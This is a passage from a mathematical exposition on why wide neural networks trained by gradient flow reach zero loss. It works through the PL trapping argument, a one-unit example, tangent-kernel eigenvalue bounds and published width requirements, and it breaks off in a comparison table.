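A gradient flow of a smooth function exists for all time unless it diverges to infinity in finite time, which is impossible for a flow that stays inside a ball. The PL inequality therefore holds along the whole flow, and the loss decays as exp(−2μt). Applying the same path-length bound from time t onwards shows that the remaining length is at most √(2L(t)/μ). This is less than R exp(−μt), so the parameters converge to a limit w*, and the loss is zero there because it is continuous. As Karimi and colleagues point out, Polyak had already shown in 1963 that under the global inequality gradient descent converges exponentially to a particular solution, and not only in its loss.

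This argument removes the apparent circularity in the fourth premise, where fast decay and small movement each seemed to depend on the other. The proof uses the inequality only before the first moment the flow could leave the ball, and until then the inequality is known to hold. Chatterjee notes that the idea closely resembles an older trapping argument by Łojasiewicz, but had not seen this exact criterion stated before. The paper also proves a version for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps, and applies the criterion to networks of fixed width with linearly independent inputs.

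The existence of a solution is part of the conclusion, not an assumption. To prove that the n nonlinear equations f(w; xᵢ) = yᵢ have a solution inside a ball, it is enough to check the slope of the loss throughout the ball and its value at the centre. When there is no solution, the criterion must therefore fail for every ball. For example, if a data set contains the same input twice, with targets 0 and 1, the loss can never fall below ¼. The two corresponding rows of J are identical, so K is singular everywhere and no positive lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue can hold.

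The theorem also shows that the solution lies within ‖r(0)‖/√μ of the starting point. Liu and colleagues observe that if moving the parameters a distance d changes the output vector by at most Λd, then no solution can be closer than ‖r(0)‖/Λ. Their existence theorem for gradient descent with finite steps assumes the inequality on a ball of radius 2Λ‖r(0)‖/μ. Since Λ² is at least μ, this radius is at least twice the bound ‖r(0)‖/√μ for gradient flow.

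A larger ball gives the flow more room but may contain points with a smaller eigenvalue, so the best constant μ(R) never increases as R grows. The criterion requires R²μ(R) to exceed ‖r(0)‖² for some R, and such an R need not exist.

### The one-unit network worked out

The network with output ab, one input equal to 1 and target 1 is small enough that we can compare the criterion with the flow's behaviour. Its kernel K is a² + b², the squared distance of (a, b) from the origin. With one data point, K is a single number, so the Rayleigh quotient equals the smallest eigenvalue. Any gap between the criterion and the flow's behaviour must therefore come from using a ball.

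Start at a = b = s with s > 0. The starting point is at distance s√2 from the origin, so the smallest kernel value in a ball of radius R < s√2 is (s√2 − R)². The initial residual is s² − 1, and the criterion becomes

R(s√2 − R) > |s² − 1|.

The left side is largest at R = s/√2, where it equals s²/2. A suitable ball therefore exists exactly when s²/2 > |s² − 1|, that is, when 2/3 < s² < 2. For s = 1.2, the best radius is about 0.85 and μ is 0.72. The criterion then guarantees a solution within 0.52 of the starting point. The flow travels 0.28, to the solution (1, 1), where the kernel is 2.

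The actual flow converges for every positive s. The equations are

da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a.

If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab satisfies

du/dt = 2u(1 − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed capacity. From any positive starting value, u tends to 1. With s = 0.01, the output starts at 0.0001 and reaches ½ at about t = 4.6, by which time the loss has fallen only from about 0.5 to 0.125. The loss then decays approximately as exp(−4t). During training, the kernel grows from 0.0002 to 2, a factor of 10,000. This is a simple example of Liu and colleagues' remark that exponential convergence does not require a nearly constant kernel.

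The criterion misses these starting points for two reasons. When s is at most ½, every ball around the start that is large enough to contain a solution also contains the origin, where the inequality fails. The flow moves directly away from the origin, but the ball extends equally in all directions. When s is between ½ and about 0.82, a ball can contain the solution and exclude the origin, but the path-length bound uses the smallest kernel value in the ball for the whole path, so it overestimates how far the flow travels. The criterion fails for a similar reason when s² is above 2. The kernel never drops below 2 along the path, but any ball large enough for the bound includes points near the origin where the kernel is much smaller.

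Now change one sign and start at a = −b = s. The kernel is again 2s², which can be as large as we like. But the product u is negative, and if v = −u, the flow gives

dv/dt = −2v(1 + v).

So v shrinks to zero, and so do both weights. The flow converges to the origin, where the gradient vanishes and the loss is ½. When the flow starts at (1, −1), the kernel is initially 2, the same as at the solution (1, 1). By t = 3, the kernel has dropped to about 0.0025, while the loss is still 0.501.

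For a general starting point (a, b), the best radius is half the point's distance from the origin, and the criterion becomes (a² + b²)/4 > |ab − 1|. The table compares this criterion with the outcome for several starting points.

| Start (a, b) | Kernel at the start | Criterion satisfied? | Where the flow ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.0002 | no | zero loss |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 2.88 | yes | zero loss |
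| (3, 3) | 18 | no | zero loss |
| (3, 0) | 9 | yes | zero loss |
| (1, −1) | 2 | no | origin, loss ½ |
| (3, −3) | 18 | no | origin, loss ½ |

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, since the flow also reaches zero loss from (0.01, 0.01) and (3, 3), which do not satisfy it. A positive eigenvalue at the start does not guarantee convergence unless it persists. For example, (3, 3) and (3, −3) have the same large kernel, but training succeeds only from (3, 3).

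In this example a conserved quantity explains which starts succeed. The two flow equations imply that a² and b² change at the same rate, so the difference Δ = a² − b² stays constant. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) uses this to write the kernel in terms of the residual alone:

K = √(Δ² + 4(1 + r)²).

The kernel therefore never falls below |Δ|. If the two weights start with different sizes, the loss decays at least as fast as exp(−2|Δ|t), and the proof doesn't need a ball. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) calls this condition sufficient imbalance, and gives sufficient margin as a second condition that guarantees exponential convergence. In this example, a margin means that the initial error |r(0)| is less than 1. The error never grows, so the output ab is always at least 1 − |r(0)|. Since the kernel is at least 2ab, it is always at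 least 2(1 − |r(0)|).

Gradient flow fails only if it starts with a = −b. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that when a and b are vectors and the output is their inner product, gradient flow likewise reaches a global minimum from every starting point except those with a = −b. A random start will almost surely avoid the line a = −b, but starting close to it slows convergence. From (1, −0.999), the flow first approaches the origin, and the output only reaches ½ at about t = 7.

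The same pattern occurs with a loss that is not a squared error. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (Sontag, 2025) studies a problem closely related to the control problem from the previous section, with loss (1 + k²)/(2(1 + k)) for a single parameter k > −1. This loss also grows without limit as k increases while its slope stays bounded, so it has no global PL constant. Sontag then replaces k with a product of two parameters, k₁k₂. Gradient flow reaches the optimum from every admissible start except those with k₁ = −k₂, and a single PL constant holds on any region where the imbalance |k₁² − k₂²| has a positive lower bound. Of two starts with the same loss, the one with the larger imbalance has the lower loss at every later time. The redundant parameter improves the convergence guarantee here, but it also creates a new stationary point at the origin.

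There is no formula for the kernel along the path of a general network, so the proof has to bound how far λ_min can fall near the start. If λ_min starts at λ₀ and stays above λ₀/2 throughout a ball around the starting point of radius slightly more than ‖r(0)‖√(2/λ₀), the trapping argument applies with μ = λ₀/2. From (1.2, 1.2), this radius is about 0.37, and the kernel stays above 1.7 in the ball, more than half its initial value of 2.88. From (1, −1), the radius is 2, and the condition fails because the ball contains the origin, where the kernel is zero.

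## Why random features give a positive eigenvalue at the start of training

The trapping argument needs the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive at the initial parameters. In a wide network, the random incoming weights of the hidden units make it positive. This is easiest to see in a model where those weights never change.

### Training only the output weights

Take the two-layer network, draw the incoming weights b₁, …, bₘ independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, and freeze them. Training then changes only the output weights a. The outputs of the frozen hidden units are random features, and the whole construction is the random-feature model. Let Φ be the n-by-m matrix with entries

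Φᵢₖ = σ(bₖ·xᵢ)/√m.

The network's outputs on the training points are Φa, so the Jacobian J equals Φ for every a, and K = ΦΦᵀ stays constant. K is the Gram matrix of the features, which contains the inner product of the feature vectors for each pair of training points.

The loss is ½‖Φa − y‖², a convex quadratic. If K is invertible, the PL inequality holds everywhere with μ = λ_min(K), so the loss decays at least as fast as exp(−2μt) from any start, and the proof doesn't need to show that the parameters stay in a ball around a(0). The flow converges to a(0) − ΦᵀK⁻¹r(0), the exact solution nearest to a(0). Its distance from a(0) is at most ‖r(0)‖/√μ, consistent with the path-length bound.

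The rank of K is at most m, so K can be invertible only if m ≥ n. Setting m = n is often not enough, because a ReLU unit with Gaussian incoming weights is inactive on any given input with probability ½. With two perpendicular inputs and two hidden units, for example, Φ is a 2-by-2 matrix whose determinant is zero with probability 9/16. So we need to know how many features beyond n are enough, and how large λ_min(K) is then.

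### What the other layers add

Most networks train their incoming weights too, which adds a positive semidefinite term to K for each of those weights. The output weights still contribute ΦΦᵀ, so

K = ΦΦᵀ + (a positive semidefinite matrix), and therefore λ_min(K) ≥ λ_min(ΦΦᵀ).

The same holds for a deep network if Φ contains the outputs of the last hidden layer. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) bases its eigenvalue bound on this inequality. The inequality requires the output weights to be trainable, but they can have any initial values. Φ changes during training, unlike in the random-feature model, so a bound on λ_min(ΦΦᵀ) for random weights applies only at the start.

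The inequality discards everything except the output layer. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, keep the contribution of every layer. Let Fₖ be the matrix of layer k's outputs on the n training points, with F₀ the inputs themselves. Let row i of Bₖ₊₁ hold the derivatives of the network's output on point i with respect to the weighted sums that enter layer k + 1. The derivative with respect to a single weight is an entry of Fₖ times an entry of Bₖ₊₁, so

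K = Σₖ (FₖFₖᵀ) ∘ (Bₖ₊₁Bₖ₊₁ᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

An inequality that Schur proved in 1911 bounds the smallest eigenvalue of each term from below. If P and Q are positive semidefinite, then λ_min(P ∘ Q) is at least λ_min(P) times the smallest diagonal entry of Q. Subtracting λ_min(P) times the identity from P leaves a positive semidefinite matrix, and its entrywise product with Q is also positive semidefinite. Hence P ∘ Q exceeds λ_min(P) times the diagonal part of Q by a positive semidefinite matrix, which gives the bound. The smallest eigenvalue of K is therefore positive if any one layer has linearly independent features and the output depends on the next layer for every training point.

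### Why the limit kernel is positive definite

Each entry of ΦΦᵀ is an average over m independent hidden units. As m grows, it approaches the expected value

Gᵢⱼ = E[σ(b·xᵢ)σ(b·xⱼ)], with b a standard Gaussian vector.

G is the output layer's share of the limit kernel. For any vector v,

vᵀGv = E[(Σᵢ vᵢσ(b·xᵢ))²].

This is never negative, and it is zero only if Σᵢ vᵢσ(b·xᵢ) vanishes for almost every b. So G is positive definite exactly when the n functions b ↦ σ(b·xᵢ) are linearly independent as functions of the weights b, with the training inputs xᵢ fixed.

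For the ReLU, the functions are independent whenever no two inputs are parallel. The function σ(b·xᵢ) is linear except on the plane b·xᵢ = 0, where it has a kink. Because no two inputs are parallel, these n planes are all different, so some point lies on the i-th plane and on none of the others. Near that point every other function is linear, so no combination of them can cancel the kink. If the sum Σⱼ vⱼσ(b·xⱼ) is zero for every b, then vᵢ must be zero, and the same holds for every i. The argument also covers the incoming weights, because their features σ′(b·xᵢ)xᵢ jump at the same planes. This is why Du and colleagues assumed that no two inputs are parallel.

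Now suppose that xⱼ = cxᵢ for some c > 0. For example, xⱼ could be the same image as xᵢ at half the brightness (c = ½). A ReLU network of any depth without biases satisfies f(w; cx) = c f(w; x) for every w. Row j of the Jacobian is then c times row i, so K is singular at every parameter value. In the example, the network's output for the darker image is always half its output for the brighter one, so it cannot fit a target of 1 for both. Adding biases to the first layer solves this problem, because it has the same effect as adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, and two different inputs are never parallel once they share that coordinate.

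Inputs that point in opposite directions are less harmful. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, a two-layer ReLU network without biases satisfies

f(x) − f(−x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ(bₖ·x),

which is linear in x. A single pair x and −x causes no difficulty. But if the data contain several such pairs and their directions are linearly dependent, as they must be when there are more than d pairs, the outputs always satisfy a linear relation and K is singular.

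Some activation functions make G singular on any large enough data set. Tsipory and colleagues note that a polynomial σ generates only a finite-dimensional space of features. With σ(z) = z² and ten input coordinates, every feature is a quadratic form in b, and these forms span a space of dimension 55. G is therefore singular for any data set of more than 55 points, however wide the network is.

### How large the eigenvalue is

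The kink argument proves that λ_min(G) is positive but gives no estimate of its size. Nguyen and colleagues obtain one by expanding σ in Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, …, where h_r has degree r. These polynomials are orthonormal for a standard Gaussian variable z, meaning that E[h_r(z)h_s(z)] is 1 if r = s and 0 otherwise. Write σ = Σ μ_r h_r, and suppose for simplicity that the inputs have length 1. Then b·xᵢ and b·xⱼ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation xᵢ·xⱼ. For two such variables with correlation ρ, the expected value of h_r(u)h_r(v) is ρ^r, and the products of polynomials of different degrees average to zero. Therefore

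Gᵢⱼ = Σ_r μ_r² (xᵢ·xⱼ)^r.

For each r, the matrix with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)^r is a Gram matrix. If we replace each input with the list of all products of r of its coordinates, the inner product of the i-th and j-th lists is (xᵢ·xⱼ)^r. These lists are the rows of the r-th Khatri–Rao power of the data matrix. Every term in the expansion is therefore positive semidefinite, so we can bound λ_min(G) from below by keeping just one term.

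A high power r makes different inputs almost perpendicular. Let ρ now be the largest value of |xᵢ·xⱼ| over pairs of different points, which is below 1 when no two inputs are parallel. The matrix of r-th powers has 1 on its diagonal and entries of size at most ρ^r elsewhere. By Gershgorin's theorem, each eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the sizes of the other entries in that row. So

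λ_min(G) ≥ μ_r² (1 − (n − 1)ρ^r).

For the ReLU and even r ≥ 2, μ_r² equals ((r − 3)!!)²/(2π r!), where the double factorial is the product of every second integer down to 1, and (−1)!! = 1. The coefficient is about 0.08 for r = 2 and then falls roughly as r^(−5/2), so moderately high powers remain usable. For 100 unit inputs whose pairwise inner products all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, choosing r = 8 makes the bracket 1 − 99/256, about 0.61. Since μ₈² is about 0.0009, λ_min(G) is at least 0.0005. This bound is loose because it keeps only the r = 8 term.

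This argument works well for random inputs in many dimensions, because the inner product of two independent random directions is typically about 1/√d, and its r-th power is about d^(−r/2). If n is at most a fixed power of d, some fixed r makes the sum of n such terms small. Nguyen and colleagues use this to prove that the smallest eigenvalue of the limit kernel of a deep ReLU network is at least a constant times d when the inputs have squared length about d. For inputs scaled to length 1, the lower bound is a constant. Both bounds hold with high probability for independent inputs from suitable zero-mean distributions, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere. In their simulations of three-layer networks, the eigenvalue grew linearly with d, consistent with the theorem. *Depth-induced NTK* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound of the same order for the kernel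 obtained by letting the depth of a network with shortcut connections, rather than its width, go to infinity.

### Two inputs at an angle

With two training points, we can compute the limit kernel exactly. Take two unit inputs at an angle θ of at most 90°, and train only the incoming weights, as in the network of Du and colleagues. Then K₁₂ is x₁·x₂ times the fraction of hidden units active on both inputs. A unit is active on an input when its weight vector makes an angle of less than 90° with that input. In the plane of the two inputs, the weight directions that satisfy both conditions form a wedge of angle π − θ out of a full circle of 2π. In the limit of large width, therefore,

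K₁₁ = K₂₂ = ½ and K₁₂ = cos θ (π − θ)/(2π).

As in the earlier example with two training points, the smaller eigenvalue belongs to the eigenvector (1, −1):

λ_min = ½ − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π).

For the output weights, averaging the product of the two ReLU outputs over the same wedge gives G₁₂ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π), again with ½ on the diagonal. When both layers train and the output weights start at ±1, the two matrices add, and their eigenvalues add too because the matrices have the same eigenvectors.

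| Angle between the inputs | λ_min, incoming weights only | λ_min, output weights only | λ_min, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 0.0073 | 0.042 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 0.00008 | 0.0029 |

When the angle θ between two inputs is small, the incoming weights contribute about θ/(2π) and the output weights about θ²/4. Only a fraction θ/π of the hidden units are active on exactly one of the inputs, but their slope σ′ changes from 0 to 1, whereas their output σ changes by at most order θ. Training the incoming weights therefore separates similar inputs much better than training the output weights alone.

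With a constant kernel and trained incoming weights, the difference between the two errors halves every 1.4 units of time at 90°, but only every 243 units at 1°.

In a larger data set, the closest pair of points still bounds λ_min from above. λ_min(K) cannot exceed the smaller eigenvalue of the 2-by-2 block for any pair of points, as can be shown with a test vector v that is zero on all the other points. Adding data points can therefore lower λ_min but never raise it. With infinitely many points, the eigenvalues can tend to zero, as Terjék and González-Sánchez (2022) note in *A Framework for Overparameterized Learning*.

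### From the limit to a finite width

A real network has a finite number of hidden units, so ΦΦᵀ differs from its expected value G. Let φₖ be the vector of unit k's outputs on the n training points. Then

ΦΦᵀ = (1/m) Σₖ φₖφₖᵀ,

an average of m independent positive semidefinite matrices, each with expected value G. Suppose first that the outputs lie between −1 and 1, as they do for the hyperbolic tangent. Then no φₖφₖᵀ has an eigenvalue above n. Write λ for λ_min(G). The matrix Chernoff bound, which extends a standard tail estimate from sums of random numbers to sums of random matrices, gives

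P(λ_min(ΦΦᵀ) ≤ λ/2) ≤ n (2/e)^(mλ/(2n)) ≈ n exp(−0.153 mλ/n).

The right side is at most δ once

m ≥ 6.6 (n/λ) log(n/δ).

With a width m of order (n/λ) log(n/δ), the smallest eigenvalue at initialisation is at least half its limiting value with probability 1 − δ. When λ is of order 1, this dependence on n is close to the best possible, because the output layer alone requires m ≥ n.

Because the bound handles all n eigenvectors at once, it needs far fewer random features than comparing the two matrices entry by entry. If every entry of ΦΦᵀ is within ε of its counterpart in G, the eigenvalues can differ by as much as nε, so keeping the difference within λ/2 requires ε to be about λ/(2n). Each entry is an average of m bounded terms, which reaches that accuracy only when m is of order n²/λ², up to a logarithmic factor. For deep ReLU networks, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an entrywise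 comparison using convergence rates from earlier work needs layers of width about n⁴.

In many cases the Chernoff width is still larger than necessary, because it covers the case where every unit responds almost identically to all n inputs. When the incoming weights train, unit k contributes a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at most ‖X‖², the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, so ‖X‖² replaces n in the exponent. For 1,000 perpendicular unit inputs, ‖X‖² is 1 and λ is ½, so about 150 hidden units are enough for a failure probability of 1 per cent. The logarithmic width in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* fits this calculation. By contrast, for bounded output-layer features with 1,000 inputs and λ = 0.1, the general formula gives a width of about 750,000 units.

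ReLU outputs have no upper bound, so the Chernoff bound does not apply to them directly. The usual remedy is to remove from the sum every unit whose vector φₖ is longer than some threshold. Removing units cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue of the sum, so any lower bound for the remaining units also holds for the full network. If the squared threshold is of order n log(n/λ), the expected matrix of the remaining features has smallest eigenvalue at least λ/2. Applying the Chernoff bound loses another factor of two, which leaves a lower bound of λ/4 for the network, and the required width grows by a factor of log(n/λ). Tsipory and colleagues found and repaired a minor error in an earlier proof of this truncation step by Banerjee and co-authors.

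For deeper networks, the argument is applied layer by layer, with each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs. Tsipory and colleagues show that when the depth is fixed, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Gram matrix at each later layer is at least a constant fraction of the first layer's λ.

### Published bounds

Some convergence theorems assume, rather than prove, that the kernel is positive definite at the start of training. Terjék and González-Sánchez do this for a broad family of deep networks. They call it their only assumption that is not mild, and cite proofs for more restricted models. In October 2026, Tsipory and colleagues surveyed the available bounds, including those of Montanari and Zhong, Bombari and co-authors, Banerjee and co-authors, and Karhadkar and co-authors. The table compares these with the bounds of Nguyen and colleagues and of Tsipory and colleagues. It gives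 widths up to constant factors, δ is the failure probability, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's expected Gram matrix.

| Result | Network | Assumption on the inputs | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montanari and Zhong | two-layer, linearised | independent and uniform on a sphere, with n at most a power of d | md at least n, up to logarithms |
| Nguyen and colleagues | deep ReLU | independent, from a distribution with strong concentration | n log n log(n/δ) in any one hidden layer |
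| Bombari and co-authors | deep | independent and random | product of the last two hidden widths above n log⁸ n |
| Banerjee and co-authors | deep | λ > 0 | n log² n in every hidden layer |
| Karhadkar and co-authors | two-layer ReLU | any two inputs separated by at least g | ‖X‖² (d³/g²) log n |
| Tsipory and colleagues | deep, with σ(0) = 0 and bounded slope | λ > 0 | (n/λ) log(n/λ) log n in every hidden layer |

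Bounds that rely on the features of one layer need about n units in that layer. Montanari and Zhong, and Bombari and co-authors, instead use the much larger number of weights between two neighbouring layers, which is the product of their widths. Bombari and co-authors require slightly more of these weights than data points. Apart from logarithmic factors, two layers of 1,000 units could then be enough for a million points, which is close to the minimum of one parameter per data point.

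The assumptions on the data differ just as much. Randomly drawn inputs are well separated with high probability, so these theorems can guarantee an eigenvalue that does not shrink as n grows. Karhadkar and co-authors do not need random data, but their lower bound on the eigenvalue for two-layer networks is only of order g²/d³. In the two-input example with trained incoming weights, the true eigenvalue shrinks only in proportion to the angle between the inputs, so a bound of order g² can be far below the true value when the inputs are close. Assuming λ > 0 is the most general option, but the size of λ must then be worked out for each data set.

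The results also differ in their failure probability, which is of order 1/m for Banerjee and co-authors and exp(−log² m) for Bombari and co-authors. Tsipory and colleagues reduce the first to an exponentially small probability, because they need to extend the estimate from the random start to later times in their convergence theorem for noisy training.

A width that makes the eigenvalue positive at the start may be too small to keep it positive during training. Nguyen and colleagues do not track how the kernel changes, and they leave open whether gradient descent provably converges for a deep ReLU network whose only wide layer has about n units.

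## Why width keeps the kernel nearly fixed

The trapping argument works if the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel stays well above zero throughout a ball around the random start. Random weights make the eigenvalue positive at the centre of the ball, and we then need to bound how far it can fall elsewhere in the ball. For smooth activation functions, the network's second derivatives give this bound. ReLU networks lack second derivatives at their kinks, so the first proof for them relied on counting the hidden units that switch on or off during training.

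### Second derivatives limit the change in the kernel

The rows of J are the gradients of the n outputs, so the outputs' second derivatives control how fast J changes. Suppose each output's matrix of second derivatives has spectral norm at most H throughout a ball of radius R around the initial parameters, meaning it stretches no vector by more than a factor of H. Moving the parameters by at most R from their initial values then changes each row of J by at most HR, and J as a whole by at most √n HR.

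Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the kernel. Write J₀ and K₀ for the values at the start, λ₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of K₀, and Λ for an upper bound on the spectral norm of J in the ball. Since

K − K₀ = J(J − J₀)ᵀ + (J − J₀)J₀ᵀ,

the kernel changes by at most 2Λ√n HR. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix moves by more than the spectral norm of the change, so

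λ_min(K(w)) ≥ λ₀ − 2Λ√n HR.

Working with J directly removes the factor Λ. The square root of λ_min(K) is the smallest singular value of J, which falls by at most √n HR within a ball of radius R. If R = √λ₀/(2√n H), this singular value stays at least half its starting value, so λ_min(K) is at least λ₀/4. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021) use this version in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*.

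The trapping criterion is ‖r(0)‖ < R√μ. With μ = λ₀/4 and this radius, it becomes

4√n H‖r(0)‖ < λ₀.

If this condition holds, gradient flow reaches zero loss within a distance 2‖r(0)‖/√λ₀ of its start, and L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−λ₀t/2). For the one-unit network with output ab and target 1, n = H = 1 and the condition is |ab − 1| < (a² + b²)/4, the same criterion we found earlier by looking for the best ball.

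### A convergence theorem with an explicit width

The condition involves the width through H. Take the two-layer network with the hyperbolic tangent as activation function, unit inputs, and output weights fixed at random signs, so that only the incoming weights train. No term of the output involves the weights of two different hidden units, so the matrix of second derivatives consists of m separate blocks. The block for unit k is

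(aₖ/√m) σ″(bₖ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and the spectral norm of the whole matrix is that of its largest block. The second derivative of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 0.77 in size, so H is at most 0.77/√m.

The kernel, by contrast, adds contributions from all m units. Each contribution is of order 1/m, because it is a product of two first derivatives of order 1/√m, so the sum stays of order 1 at any width. Widening the network therefore lowers H but leaves λ₀ roughly unchanged. The condition becomes

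m > 9.5 n‖r(0)‖²/λ₀².

We can now assemble the whole proof. Suppose that the targets lie between −1 and 1 and that the limit kernel has smallest eigenvalue λ > 0. The expected value of ‖r(0)‖² is at most 2n, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 2n/δ with probability at most δ. The matrix Chernoff bound from the previous section gives λ₀ ≥ λ/2, again with failure probability at most δ. Substituting both into the condition yields the following theorem. If

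m ≥ 76 n²/(λ²δ),

then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, gradient flow converges to a network that fits every training point exactly, and L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−λt/4) for all t. With n = 100 and λ = δ = 0.1, the required width is about 760 million.

For inputs that point in many different directions, this width is larger than necessary. The factor √n in the bound on J came from assuming that the changes in the rows could all align. In this network ‖X‖ can replace √n, where ‖X‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. For n random unit inputs in d dimensions, with n larger than d, ‖X‖² is of order n/d. The required width then falls to order n²/d, or about n² parameters. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reached this parameter count in 2020. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) summarises their condition as requiring the square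 root of the number of parameters to exceed the number of training points.

The total distance the parameters move stays of the same order as the width m grows. The upper bound 2‖r(0)‖/√λ₀ on this distance does not depend on m, and neither does the lower bound ‖r(0)‖/Λ, as long as Λ stays of order 1. But the movement is spread over m units, so a typical unit's weights move by only about 1/√m. The kernel changes by a similar amount, and the network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the initial parameters. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for shallow networks, the predictions of the trained network and the trained linear approximation differ by order 1/√m.

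In a deep network, units in different layers interact, so the second derivatives no longer split into separate blocks. Liu and colleagues rely on their own earlier theorem that H is still at most of order R^(3L)/√m with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, for a network with L hidden layers and smooth activation functions. Substituting this into their bound on the kernel gives a sufficient width of order

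nR^(6L+2)/(λ₀ − μ)².

This grows faster than linearly in n because the radius R also depends on n, although it looks linear and later surveys list it that way. R has to be at least proportional to ‖r(0)‖, which is about √n when each residual has size 1. Even with one hidden layer, R⁸ then contributes another factor of n⁴.

Liu and colleagues also consider networks that apply a nonlinear function to the final output. The slope of this function varies with the output, so the kernel can change substantially at any width. But if the absolute value of the slope never falls below ρ, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least ρ² times that of the network without the final function, and the local PL inequality still holds.

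### The first ReLU proof

In the network of Du and colleagues, which also trains only the incoming weights, Kᵢⱼ equals xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of hidden units active on both inputs. The kernel therefore stays constant until some unit switches on or off for some training input. Their 2018 proof assumes unit-norm inputs, bounded targets and Gaussian incoming weights. It takes the network to be wide enough that λ_min(K) is at least 3λ/4 at initialisation, then bounds how much the switches can change K.

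1. Each weight vector moves by order 1/√m. The gradient with respect to bₖ has length at most √(n/m)‖r‖. As long as λ_min(K) is at least λ/2, the residual shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt/2). Integrating over time shows that no weight vector moves further than D = 2√n‖r(0)‖/(λ√m). (The published lemma omits the factor 2, which does not affect the order of the final width.)
2. Few units switch. If bₖ moves a distance of at most R, unit k can switch on input xᵢ only if bₖ·xᵢ started between −R and R. The starting value is a standard Gaussian number, so this has probability at most 0.8R.
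3. The kernel stays close to its starting value. Each entry changes by at most the fraction of units that can switch on one of its two inputs, which is at most 1.6R on average. Summing over all n² entries and applying Markov's inequality bounds the total change by 1.6n²R/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. If R = 0.15λδ/n², the change is less than λ/4, so λ_min(K) stays above λ/2.
4. The loss keeps falling. If D is less than R, the eigenvalue bound holds for all time, and the loss is at most L(0) exp(−λt). In the normalisation used here, this corresponds to μ = λ/2.

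The bound on the movement assumes that the eigenvalue stays above λ/2, while the bound on the eigenvalue assumes that each weight vector has moved at most R. The reasoning is not circular, for the same reason as in the trapping argument. As long as every weight vector has moved less than R, the eigenvalue bound holds, so none can have moved further than D. Since D is less than R, no weight vector ever moves as far as R.

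The bound on the kernel covers every choice of weights within R of the start. This matters because the trained weights depend on the random initial weights, so a probability estimate for one fixed choice of new weights would not apply to them.

To make D less than R, the width must be of order n⁵‖r(0)‖²/(λ⁴δ²). Since ‖r(0)‖² is at most of order n/δ with high probability, this gives the published condition,

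m of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³).

For n = 100 and λ = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁹ hidden units before multiplying by its constant, which is above 100 in this derivation. Most of the dependence on n comes from adding up the changes in all n² kernel entries, which forces R to be of order 1/n². The width scales as 1/R², which contributes a factor of n⁴.

Du and colleagues thought the bound could be improved and said they had used only the simplest probability estimates. They trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random unit inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random targets. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller share of units switched, and the largest movement of any weight vector was smaller, as expected from the proof.

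### How much width later proofs need

Much of the later work reduced the exponent of n. The published bounds are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions about the data and the initial weights. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, converts the bounds of Du and colleagues, Song and Yang (2019), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), and a 2021 paper by Nguyen to a common setting. This setting uses squared error, ReLU units and n random inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and λ is of order 1.

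Training the output weights makes ReLU networks easier to analyse. This adds ΦΦᵀ to the kernel, where Φ holds the hidden units' outputs divided by √m. A ReLU's slope jumps when the unit switches, but its output changes by no more than its input does. So if the incoming weights move a total distance R, Φ changes by at most ‖X‖R/√m, however many units switch. The earlier argument then applies with λ₀ as the smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ at the start, and a width of 16‖X‖²‖r(0)‖²/λ₀² is enough for gradient flow. For random inputs, this width is again of order n²/d, although it must also be at least n for ΦΦᵀ to be invertible.

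Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022), in *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, start from the same bound on Φ. They follow the integral of √L over time, which controls how far the weights have moved, instead of requiring the eigenvalue bound on a whole ball. They show that this integral satisfies a differential inequality and stays bounded when the width is of order n^1.25. Their result also covers stochastic gradient descent with sufficiently small steps, but they do not specify how small.

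Song and colleagues study smooth activation functions and train both layers. When n is a fixed power of d, they need a width of order n^1.5/d, or about n^1.5 parameters. Their eigenvalue bound uses only the output layer's features, so the width cannot fall below n, and the required width is of order n when d is about √n. They also assume, without proof, that the output weights stay bounded throughout training, and suggest enforcing this by projecting the weights back after each step.

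The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and assumes that d is at most n. The last column evaluates each formula for 10,000 inputs in 100 dimensions.

| Result | Activation | Layers trained | Sufficient width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | incoming | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
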